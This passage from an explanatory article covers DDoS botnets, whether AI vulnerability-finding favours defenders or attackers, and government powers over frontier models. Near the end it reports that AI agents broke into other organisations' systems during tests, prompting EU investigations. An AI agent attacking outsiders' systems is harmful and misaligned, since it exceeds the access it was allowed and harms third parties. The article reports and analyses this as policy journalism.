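The targets of attacks can protect themselves too. According to Cloudflare, 96% of the attacks in the third quarter ended within ten minutes, too soon for a person to react, so its systems block them automatically. Its network can handle 500 terabits per second, about 16 times the 31.4 terabits of the record attack by Aisuru and KimWolf. Cloudflare sells protection, but the figures make it plausible that even a much larger botnet couldn't overwhelm the best-protected sites by volume alone. Without such protection, an attack of less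 than one gigabit per second can be enough to take down a server. According to CyberScoop, the new version of KimWolf also makes its requests look like ordinary web browsing, so they are harder to filter out without turning away real visitors.

### Do defenders gain more from AI?

Optimists make a good argument that defenders have advantages over attackers. A software maker has the source code, can search all of it before release, and can protect every user with a single fix, while an attacker often has to work without the source code. Restricted releases also give defenders the strongest models first.

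There is some evidence for this. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, though the models' training data may have included some of them. Mozilla's experience is more convincing. It has used successive Claude models to search its browser Firefox for flaws, and Help Net Security quotes its engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Firefox evidently still had many flaws that the earlier model had missed, and an attacker with an equally good model could have looked for them too.

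After a flaw is found, someone has to fix it, and then every owner has to install the fix. The system that Google found on an attacker's server showed that AI can turn a published fix into an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers have little time to do this to a browser that updates itself, but they can attack a television box whose maker has stopped publishing updates for as long as it stays in use.

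A botnet can be built from the devices that don't get a security fix in time. If ten million devices share a flaw and 90% are fixed in time, which would be an excellent result, a million are still vulnerable. That is more than the average of about 750,000 devices in each of the four botnets in the March operation. AI will probably help defenders more than attackers where someone maintains the software. But household devices in botnets mostly have software that nobody maintains, and there AI will probably help attackers more.

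### What governments can do

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not require licensing. Early access lets officials test what a model can do and warn the operators of important networks. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was withholding the details.

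The government has also taken the stronger step of forcing models offline. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both, and they returned on July 1. This showed that a government can get a dangerous model offline within days, and it led to a better filter, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. The order worked only because Anthropic runs the models itself. Such an order can't remove a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

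The European Union has had comparable powers since August 2, 2026. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

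These investigations address the real danger of agents attacking outsiders with no criminal behind them. They may fail, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). They also have little to do with the criminals who used Cairn with Chinese models. The Commission could in principle fine a company that releases a dangerous open-weight model in Europe, but it couldn't recall the copies.
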